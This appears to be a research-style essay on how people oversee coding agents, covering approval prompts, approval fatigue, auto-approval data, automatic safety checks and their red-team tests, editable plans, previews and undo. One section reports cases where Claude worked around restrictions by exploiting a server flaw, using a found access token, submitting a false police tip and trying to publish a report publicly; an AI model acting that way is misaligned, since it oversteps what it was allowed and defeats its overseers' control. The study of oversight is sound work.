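A current agent can explain a program in as much detail as the user wants, and it can usually update the program for a renamed column faster than she could find the right line. That is enough for many programs. If the chart program is easy to check against the sheet and nothing important depends on it, she has little reason to study the code. Eleven of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said they were happier to hand over work that was simple, non-critical or easy to verify.

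Her understanding matters most when the agent has misunderstood the request. Suppose it ranks products by units sold when she meant sales value. The code runs, the agent's tests pass, and its explanation of each line is accurate. The mistake will probably go uncorrected unless she knows that the program counts units and realises that this is wrong. She needs to understand what the program does with her orders, but she doesn't need to remember how the code is worded, so some of the memory loss in these experiments would do her no harm.

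A user's understanding is also valuable because it can be independent of the agent's. If an agent reviewing its own code catches 90 of every 100 faults, and the user catches half of the rest by her own reasoning, five remain. If she judges the code only by the agent's explanation, she will tend to miss the same ten faults the agent missed. Tests she specifies herself, or a review by a different model, can provide some of this independence without requiring her to read the code.

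Agents are not yet dependable enough for programmers to skip such checks. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) concludes that they don't, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop of pasting in an error message, receiving new code, and finding that it failed too. Better models should make these loops rarer, but Bainbridge's point about taking over will apply to the ones that remain.

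Being able to repair code without an assistant matters in fewer situations. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work, and another would be an urgent fault in a payment system that the agent couldn't fix. Not every user needs this ability, as long as someone they can reach has it. A shop owner with a chart program can wait a day or hire a programmer, but a company that runs its own payment system needs people who can repair it without the assistant.

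Beginners used to learn on simple tasks, which are among the easiest to give to an agent. For a trainee, learning may matter more than producing a working program. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result. They took only four and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything, and they scored 86% instead of 39%. Two people are too few to show that the method works, but the extra time is short enough for an employer to try it with trainees and test them afterwards without the assistant.

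## Approving, watching and interrupting an agent at work

A user can review a finished program whenever she likes, but an agent may delete files, install software or send messages while it is still working. She can control those actions by approving each one in advance, watching the agent and interrupting it, or relying on an automatic check.

### The approval cycle

Suppose the owner of the orders sheet has a coding agent prepare her monthly sales report. With manual approval, the work goes through a repeating cycle:

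1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a script that removes duplicate orders.
2. The product pauses the agent and shows her a prompt, which contains the command or a short summary of it.
3. She accepts or refuses. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let her give a broader permission, so that similar actions won't need a prompt.
4. The agent acts or, if she refused, looks for another way to continue. Soon it proposes the next action.

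An approval prompt often contains too little information for a good decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so the user would have to open it to know what she was accepting. Even reading the script may not be enough. If it deletes row 9, she also needs to know that this customer often places the same order twice, which isn't in the script.

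Most approval prompts are for harmless actions. Suppose a user gets 100 prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is for an action that would do damage. Reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, and accepting it without reading takes one. Over ten working days, careful reading takes an extra 14 × 1,000 = 14,000 seconds, or nearly four hours, to stop one harmful action. That time is very well spent if the agent could delete the company's customer database, but not if the worst outcome is a lost draft.

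Either way, her experience will make her more likely to accept. If she accepts everything, she makes the right choice 999 times in 1,000 and gets on with her work sooner. The chance that a five-day week contains no harmful prompt is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so she may go weeks without any sign that reading was worthwhile. These figures are invented, but any long run of harmless prompts has the same effect. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is usually called approval fatigue. It is a form of complacency, but the user still appears to be checking because she clicks a button each time.

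The problem is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research which found that few people paid attention to or understood permission screens when installing apps, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may also approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A product that treats fifty past approvals as a sign of trust could therefore be relying on clicks made out of habit, tiredness or pressure.

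Some users respond by turning the prompts off. The study of file damage collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 of those, the agent had been acting without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both. The reports show that uninformative prompts and switched-off prompts are both problems in practice, but they can't show how often auto-approval leads to damage, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

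### From approving to interrupting

The best data on how people supervise agents over time come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and turns of over 45 minutes were rare.

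Anthropic concluded that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirecting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly took the data to mean that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how little had changed, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, which is large in proportion but leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

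There is a more mechanical explanation for at least some of the rise. A user who approves each action can object at the next prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns on auto-approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent in the middle of a turn. She could therefore interrupt more often while stepping in less often overall.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose people who approve manually interrupt in m% of turns, people who auto-approve interrupt in a%, and neither rate changes with experience. If shares of sessions are also roughly shares of turns, then

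0.8m + 0.2a = 5 for new users, and

0.6m + 0.4a = 9 for experienced ones.

The switch to auto-approval could account for the whole rise from 5% to 9% only if auto-approving users interrupted about 21% of the time and the others about 1%. If those rates were 9% and 4% instead, the switch would raise the overall rate from 5% to only 6%, and something else would have to explain the other three points. Separate interruption rates for the two groups would show how much of the rise came from the switch.

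Anthropic itself suggests other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so beginners may have approved each action only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. There is probably a selection effect too. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

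An interruption is also weak evidence of careful monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which a language model sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. That could be all the correction the agent needed, or a small part of it. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A drop in interventions can therefore reflect a better agent rather than less careful users.

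Users can't realistically watch everything an agent does. In its later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Long turns raise that average, but a typical user probably still can't read the output as fast as the agent produces it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users also have to pursue their own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step, and that they often can't keep up.

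*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read approval requests less closely. This still needs testing, but it is sensible, because someone who expects to catch a problem during the work has less reason to study a request beforehand.

The February data therefore show that experienced users haven't simply left their agents unattended, but not how much those users notice. An experimenter could measure this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many people catch them when approving each step and when watching.

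### When the agent asks

The agent can also start the conversation. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model sorted 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
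| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Questions about the approach are probably the most useful of these for user control. If the agent asks whether to rank products by units sold or by sales value, the user makes a decision that shapes the whole report without having to understand any code. But the agent can only ask about uncertainty it detects, and Anthropic acknowledged that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

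People are involved in a smaller share of an agent's actions when the task is complex. Among actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise an agent least closely on the tasks where it has the most room to make mistakes.

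### Decisions people are equipped to make

Approval prompts mostly concern how the agent does the work. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people left most of these execution decisions to the agent and made most of the planning decisions themselves. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

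Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from how often each deserved rejection. But it also fits the division of decisions between user and agent, since a user who knows what she wants can object to a plan without knowing the command that would carry it out.

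Knowledge of the task mattered a good deal. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task, as distinct from their programming ability or experience with Claude Code. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could say exactly which rules a script for checking accounts must enforce. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

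| Outcome | Novice | More expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other groups) |

These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the task, among other things. But the expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A session that went badly for other reasons might make its user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

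The direction of the result is still believable, and it suggests that approval prompts misdirect the user's effort. The accountant could use her knowledge of accounting to spot a wrong rule in a plan and help the agent recover from it, but not to judge a prompt that shows her one line of code.

### Automatic checking by default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. Its main argument was that manual approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

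A high acceptance rate doesn't show that people were careless, because if 97% of the requests were reasonable, a perfect reviewer would accept 97% too. More telling, the announcement reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the product not to ask again about commands. For these users, automatic checking could mean more supervision than they had before, but anyone who read each prompt carefully would have less say.

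Anthropic reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The published results come from four kinds of test:

| Test | Auto mode | People approving manually |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | Blocked 89% | Refused 13.6% |
| Real sessions that a safety system had flagged | 2.4% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | 6.3% did |
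| Simulated attacks, by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements | No figure |
| 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, by Trajectory Labs | None succeeded | No figure |

Only the first two tests compare auto mode with people. The fourth compares it with the same models running without permission checks. Attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without those checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the automatic check adds.

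The experiment with testers is the strongest evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester accepted it. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers accepted, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If users are no more attentive than these testers, adding their approval to the automatic check would stop very few more dangerous commands.

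The testers worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and they might have been more careful with their employer's database. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain some of the fall.

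The same figures support an argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which concludes from modelling that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires. Suppose one system refers every dangerous command to a tired user, who stops 5% of them. A more selective system that refers only 40% of them to a fresh user, who stops 17% of those, would stop 6.8% overall (0.4 × 17%). Both systems would let more than 90% of dangerous commands through, so fewer prompts can't be the whole remedy.

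The result from real sessions is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and people who use auto mode may do different work. The percentages also apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. If, hypothetically, it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (7.2 sessions in 100,000, compared with 6.3 in manual mode). Without the real flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode is safer across all sessions.

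### Harm, intent and understanding

All four tests measure whether something harmful happened or could have happened. User control also requires that the agent do what the user meant and that the user know what it did.

The tests partly account for the user's intent. The analysis of real sessions counted only harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and the automatic check compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because it went far beyond the request.

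The check has also had most difficulty judging intent. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

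An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do the wrong job. If it ranks products by units when its owner meant sales value, nothing it does is destructive or irreversible, and no data leaves her computer, so a check designed to prevent damage would not block the chart. Deleting row 9 might also pass, since it is a small change to a file she asked the agent to edit.

None of the published measures tests users' understanding. Manual approval probably didn't provide much understanding either for the testers who accepted 86% of the dangerous commands, but its prompts gave users an occasion to look at the work. Automatic checking removes most of those occasions. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode lead to an interruption for the user. In the rest, the check doesn't prompt the user to look at the work before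 the agent stops.

Anthropic also found that business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes. Those customers had chosen the mode, so it may not have caused the increase. If it did, people also have about 25% more sets of changes to understand. A fair test of control would let people work in each mode for an hour, then stop them and ask which files had changed, why, and what the program would do with next month's orders. The test should also include a few harmless-looking mistakes about what the user wanted.

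Even with auto mode, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article said that the automatic check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. But careful reviewers and people who approve out of habit see the same prompts and get the same default.

### When the agent should have stopped

Approving, watching and automatic checking all work only if the agent stops when told "no". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude met a restriction and continued another way. They included exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic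 judged the practical effects minimal and called most of the cases "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes a case in which the model needed data from a local government's map site, found an access token in the site's configuration file, and used it to request the data directly. Many of the cases arose in ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thought that clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them, but noted that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

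The restriction was less obvious in the best-known case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found most of the cases in the report by going back through records of past runs.

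These cases came mainly from evaluations, which Anthropic repeats hundreds or thousands of times per task, so they don't show how often agents do this in offices. The same tendency also appeared in ordinary work at the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, an automatic check, blocked the attempt, which a tired reviewer might have accepted, and asked the user what to do next.

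It also shows why refusing an action may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This often helps because the user objected only to the method and still wants the result. But the agent may not know whether she objected to the method or the result. If the owner of the orders sheet refuses to let the agent delete row 9, it might keep the row but filter it out of the chart, and her manager would see the same wrong figures.

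## Plans, previews, undo and adjustable automation

Designers have tried features that give users more control than accepting or refusing each action, while still leaving most of the work to the assistant. A user might edit a plan, preview each change, undo a mistake, watch a display of the assistant's work, or change the level of automation during the task.

### Plans the user can edit

An editable plan lists an assistant's proposed steps, often with the assumptions behind them. Its main purpose is to let the user steer the assistant by changing steps before they take effect, but it should also help her understand the approach.

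*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools. One was an ordinary chat that solved the whole task and then took follow-up requests. Another worked one step at a time, with editable assumptions and code at each step. The third presented all its assumptions, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit any of them. Eighteen people did two tasks with each tool. The researchers chose tasks that every tool got wrong without help. In one task, the tool had to find the five best-rated Nivea products, but it overlooked the company's sub-brands and misread the ratings.

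People felt more in control with both editable tools than with the chat, and found it easier to intervene and check the results. They weren't faster or more successful, though the success rate is a weak measure because the researchers gave hints to anyone who stopped too early. This happened 31 times in 108 attempts: 13 with the chat, 10 with the three-part tool and 8 with the stepwise one. Chance could easily explain those differences (p = .61).

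When someone changed an early step, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits they had made there, so some people avoided correcting early steps. One suggested that the tool should instead highlight the later parts that no longer fit, which seems a better design.

### When a wrong plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice a bad plan. Its 248 participants used an agent built on the now outdated GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

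In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed the task from the original plan. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it to produce the right outcome. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got a correct result.

Editing could also make a good plan worse. The original plan for the alarm task was correct, and the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time when people left the plan alone. When people could edit the plan, the success rate fell to between 75% and 82%. People also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating when they were involved in planning.

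A plausible but wrong plan can clearly mislead people, though the study probably overstates how often. It counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even though the agent repaid a credit card correctly 78% of the time when following one such plan. The rule of one action per step was also peculiar to this system, and people had to learn it from a tutorial.

Reviewing a plan can't replace control over the work that follows, because an agent can carry out a correct plan badly. For a trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time by itself, and 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions.

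### What a careful review costs

Coding agents now come with plan modes, in which the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before changing anything. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a more structured version for Claude Code and Codex. The plan separates assumptions backed by evidence from those the agent merely asserts, lists the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each phase with a test. The user can comment on any line or reject an assumption.

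Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's own plan mode. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode. With Waypoint, they made more requests about what the software should do (15 compared with 7) and about tests and evidence (20 compared with 6). They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unattended.

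However, they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, although 15 of the 16 thought Waypoint had given them a better understanding. A quiz this short could miss a small gain, but it is concerning that participants were more willing to delegate without measurably understanding more.

Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that people had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The requests differed between the two kinds of plan, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it does show that an agent may not do everything in a plan the user has accepted. One agent skipped the planned web and mobile work and still passed every test of the feature's required behaviour.

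Sixteen agents that worked without any plan did the same. When a request is already clear, a plan may add little beyond the preferences people put into it. If clearing up a misunderstanding takes an hour, the extra ten minutes of review save time overall only if they prevent a misunderstanding in more than one task in six.

People also seem to prefer answering questions and commenting to rewriting. Waypoint users left 56 comments and made two direct edits. When Kumar and colleagues tested a plan mode for Excel, only two of 24 people edited the plan in its pane, but participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With the plan mode, 14% of people's requirements came up only after the agent had changed the sheet, compared with 41% without it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes joint planning as early interaction that saves effort later, but in this experiment, working with the plan mode still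 took longer overall, at 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8. For office work, a few good questions may therefore be more useful than an elaborate plan editor.

### Seeing what will change

A preview shows the old and new contents side by side before the assistant makes a change. This helps the user understand the change and correct it before anything depends on it. On the orders sheet, the preview would show row 9 crossed out beside row 6.

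Like a detailed plan, a preview can be too long to read. At two seconds a row, 300 changed rows would take ten minutes. A preview also shows only the changes the assistant plans to make, so a duplicate it has missed won't appear. *Plover* (2026) applies previews to plans, placing the current and revised versions side by side with a short summary of the steps that differ, so the user doesn't have to reread the whole plan after each revision.

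TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance*, also covers things that should stay the same. If a user postpones a project briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. The screen lists what the user wants, what the agent must preserve and what the applications currently show. A separate step then rechecks the applications before the task counts as finished. In automated tests, TaskVM met every requirement on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly, but took about 2.2 times as long.

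People felt more in control with TaskVM than with a chat version, but their interventions succeeded equally often with both, in 18 of 35 scored cases each. They correctly answered 85% of questions about the state of the task with TaskVM and 73% with the chat version. Only eight people answered such questions in both versions, so this is weak evidence that people understood the task better with TaskVM.

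### What undo can restore

Undo and checkpoints, which are saved states the user can return to, let users correct mistakes. They take almost no time until something goes wrong, and people use them. Eleven of the study's 37 participants rolled something back in TaskVM, compared with two in the chat version.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a complete undo. The system must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by any outsider. A saved copy of the orders sheet meets the first condition and usually the second, but the third fails as soon as the chart reaches someone outside the company.

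| Action | What the user can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a row, with a saved copy | Restore the row | Charts and decisions based on the wrong data |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one or acted on it |
| Making a payment | Ask for a refund | Fees, delay or a refusal |
| Deleting a file with no backup | Rebuild it by hand | Lost data |
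| Publishing confidential figures | Take them down | Readers' copies, and what they remember |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, and the outside world, which it can only sometimes restore. For example, removing a payment from an agent's context does not reverse the payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that rollback is the rarest capability and is even rarer for outside effects such as payments and deletions.

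Undo can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had a second person edit a file after an agent changed it. Restoring the whole earlier copy erased the second person's edit every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. On the orders sheet, going back to yesterday's version would restore row 9 but lose an order that a colleague added this morning.

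Whether undo works can depend on details that a user is unlikely to know. In the browser versions tested, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Even classifying actions by how reversible they are is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools, but when Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft.

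Saving most approval prompts for actions that the user can't undo is still sensible, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 harmless recorded sessions, the rules required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change.

### Showing what the automation is doing

If automation leaves people unprepared for its failures, a designer can lower the level of automation, but doing so also loses some of the routine benefit. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, proposed transparency as an alternative, meaning a clear display of what the automation is doing and why, or of the raw data it is using. He called this a possible "free lunch" because, if the display restored people's awareness of the situation, they could handle failures better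 without giving up any help.

His main evidence came from Fitri Trapsilawati's air traffic control experiments, which involved 48 people with experience of that work. An automated aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. The usual radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes climbs and descents hard to picture, so half the participants also had a side view. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. People with the side view coped with this first failure much better. They also did slightly better in routine work and knew more about the traffic.

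This is promising support for the "free lunch", but the experiments tested failures only of an aid that recommended decisions. Without testing failures of a less automated aid, they can't show how much of the routine-failure trade-off the display removed. Wickens noted that "the full experiment remains to be done".

The source of the displayed information probably matters a great deal. The side view showed the aircraft themselves, so controllers could use it to judge the aid's advice. Wickens also described an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, where an on-screen line marked the path to follow. On the last trial, wrong coordinates sent both the line and the autopilot towards a table, so checking the arm against the line would not have revealed the error.

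For a spreadsheet assistant, the closest thing to the side view is a list of the orders behind each bar of the chart. An explanation written by the assistant is more like the line, because it may repeat the mistake it should reveal. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people accept AI recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct, while sources could help people judge when to rely on them.

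Transparency can also slow users down. A controller can glance at a second view while working, but someone who has to read two pages about a chart may prefer to make the chart herself.

### Automation that changes level

A fixed level of automation rarely suits every task. Adaptable systems let the user change the level, while adaptive systems change it automatically. Both can help the user steer by giving her more of the work when her judgement matters and less when she is overloaded.

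In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies, mostly of operators in settings such as process control and drone supervision. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, changeable automation lowered workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved performance by 0.35. Measures of safety, including how well people handled failures, improved by 0.30, although the true average could plausibly be as low as 0.05.

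These averages combine adaptable and adaptive systems, so they don't show who should control the level of automation. Some individual experiments are more informative. Under high stress, people who set the level themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than people whose system set it for them. Among systems that adjusted themselves, those that responded to the operator's state, such as signs of overload, helped most. Systems that stepped in when performance dropped had the least consistent benefits, and some operators worried that the machine would take over whenever they faltered.

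An adaptable system takes some of the user's attention, because she has to notice when the level of automation is wrong and change it. She can also forget to change it back. If she lets the assistant tidy a draft without asking and then opens the invoices, the same setting may be dangerous.

A user of an adaptive system may not know that its level of automation has changed. Mode confusion means believing that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Johnson warns that a person may then fail to take over because she expects the automation to deal with the problem. If the user doesn't notice that an assistant has started asking for approval, the work waits, but if she doesn't notice that it has stopped, it may send an email she expected to review. A reasonable rule is that the software may lower its own level but only the user may raise it, although an overnight job could then stall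 until morning.

A label showing what the agent is doing helps if it is accurate. Plover's screen shows whether the agent is planning, working, paused or waiting for the user, and whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked. In Kumar and colleagues' prototype, a button beside the text box shows whether plan mode is on, and the agent starts work only when the user clicks to run the plan. In early trials, a single agent with instructions for both modes sometimes tried to edit the sheet when it was supposed to be planning. The researchers fixed this by giving planning to a separate agent with no editing tools, because a limit enforced by the software is more reliable than an instruction to the model.

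### An assistant for the orders sheet

Suppose a designer combines these features in an assistant that charts the best-selling products and emails the chart to the user's manager. It starts in a planning mode in which it can't edit anything, and asks whether "best-selling" means units or money. Its plan then has four lines:

1. Use the 12 orders on this sheet, dated 1 to 30 September.
2. Rows 6 and 9 have the same customer, product and quantity, but their dates are two days apart. Keep both, or delete row 9?
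3. Chart the five products with the highest totals.
4. Draft an email to your manager, but don't send it.

Once the user starts the work, the assistant previews any changed cells alongside their old values. Clicking a bar in the chart lists the orders behind it. Undo reverses a single change, keeps a colleague's later edits and redraws the chart. The email goes out only when she presses "send". The current mode appears beside the text box, and only she can let the assistant act with less approval.

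All this might take her a minute or two, which is reasonable for a chart her manager will use to order stock but too long for one she will glance at and close. She should therefore be able to skip the plan when the assistant is only making changes she can undo.

Several errors could still get through:

| Error | Why the features might not stop it |
|---|---|
| The sheet is missing three orders that came in by phone | The plan, the preview and the chart all agree with the sheet |
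| "Mug, blue" and "Blue mug" are the same product, so its sales are split in two | The assistant doesn't recognise the match, so it neither asks nor changes anything |
| She chooses units, but her manager needs sales value | The assistant does exactly what she asked |
| She clicks "delete row 9" without reading the question | The question works only if she thinks about it |
| She keeps row 9, but the assistant filters it out of the chart | No cell changes, so the preview is empty |
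| The emailed chart contains a hidden copy of the customer list | The email looks right, and she can't recall the data once someone has opened it |

Software could catch some of these mistakes. It could check the finished chart against the accepted plan, which would expose the filter, and send the chart as a plain image, which would leave out the customer list. Finding the missing phone orders requires information from outside the sheet, such as the number of invoices for September. That count wouldn't reveal the split product, because all its orders are in the sheet under one name or the other. To catch that mistake, the user would probably have to know that blue mugs usually sell well and wonder why they aren't in the top five.
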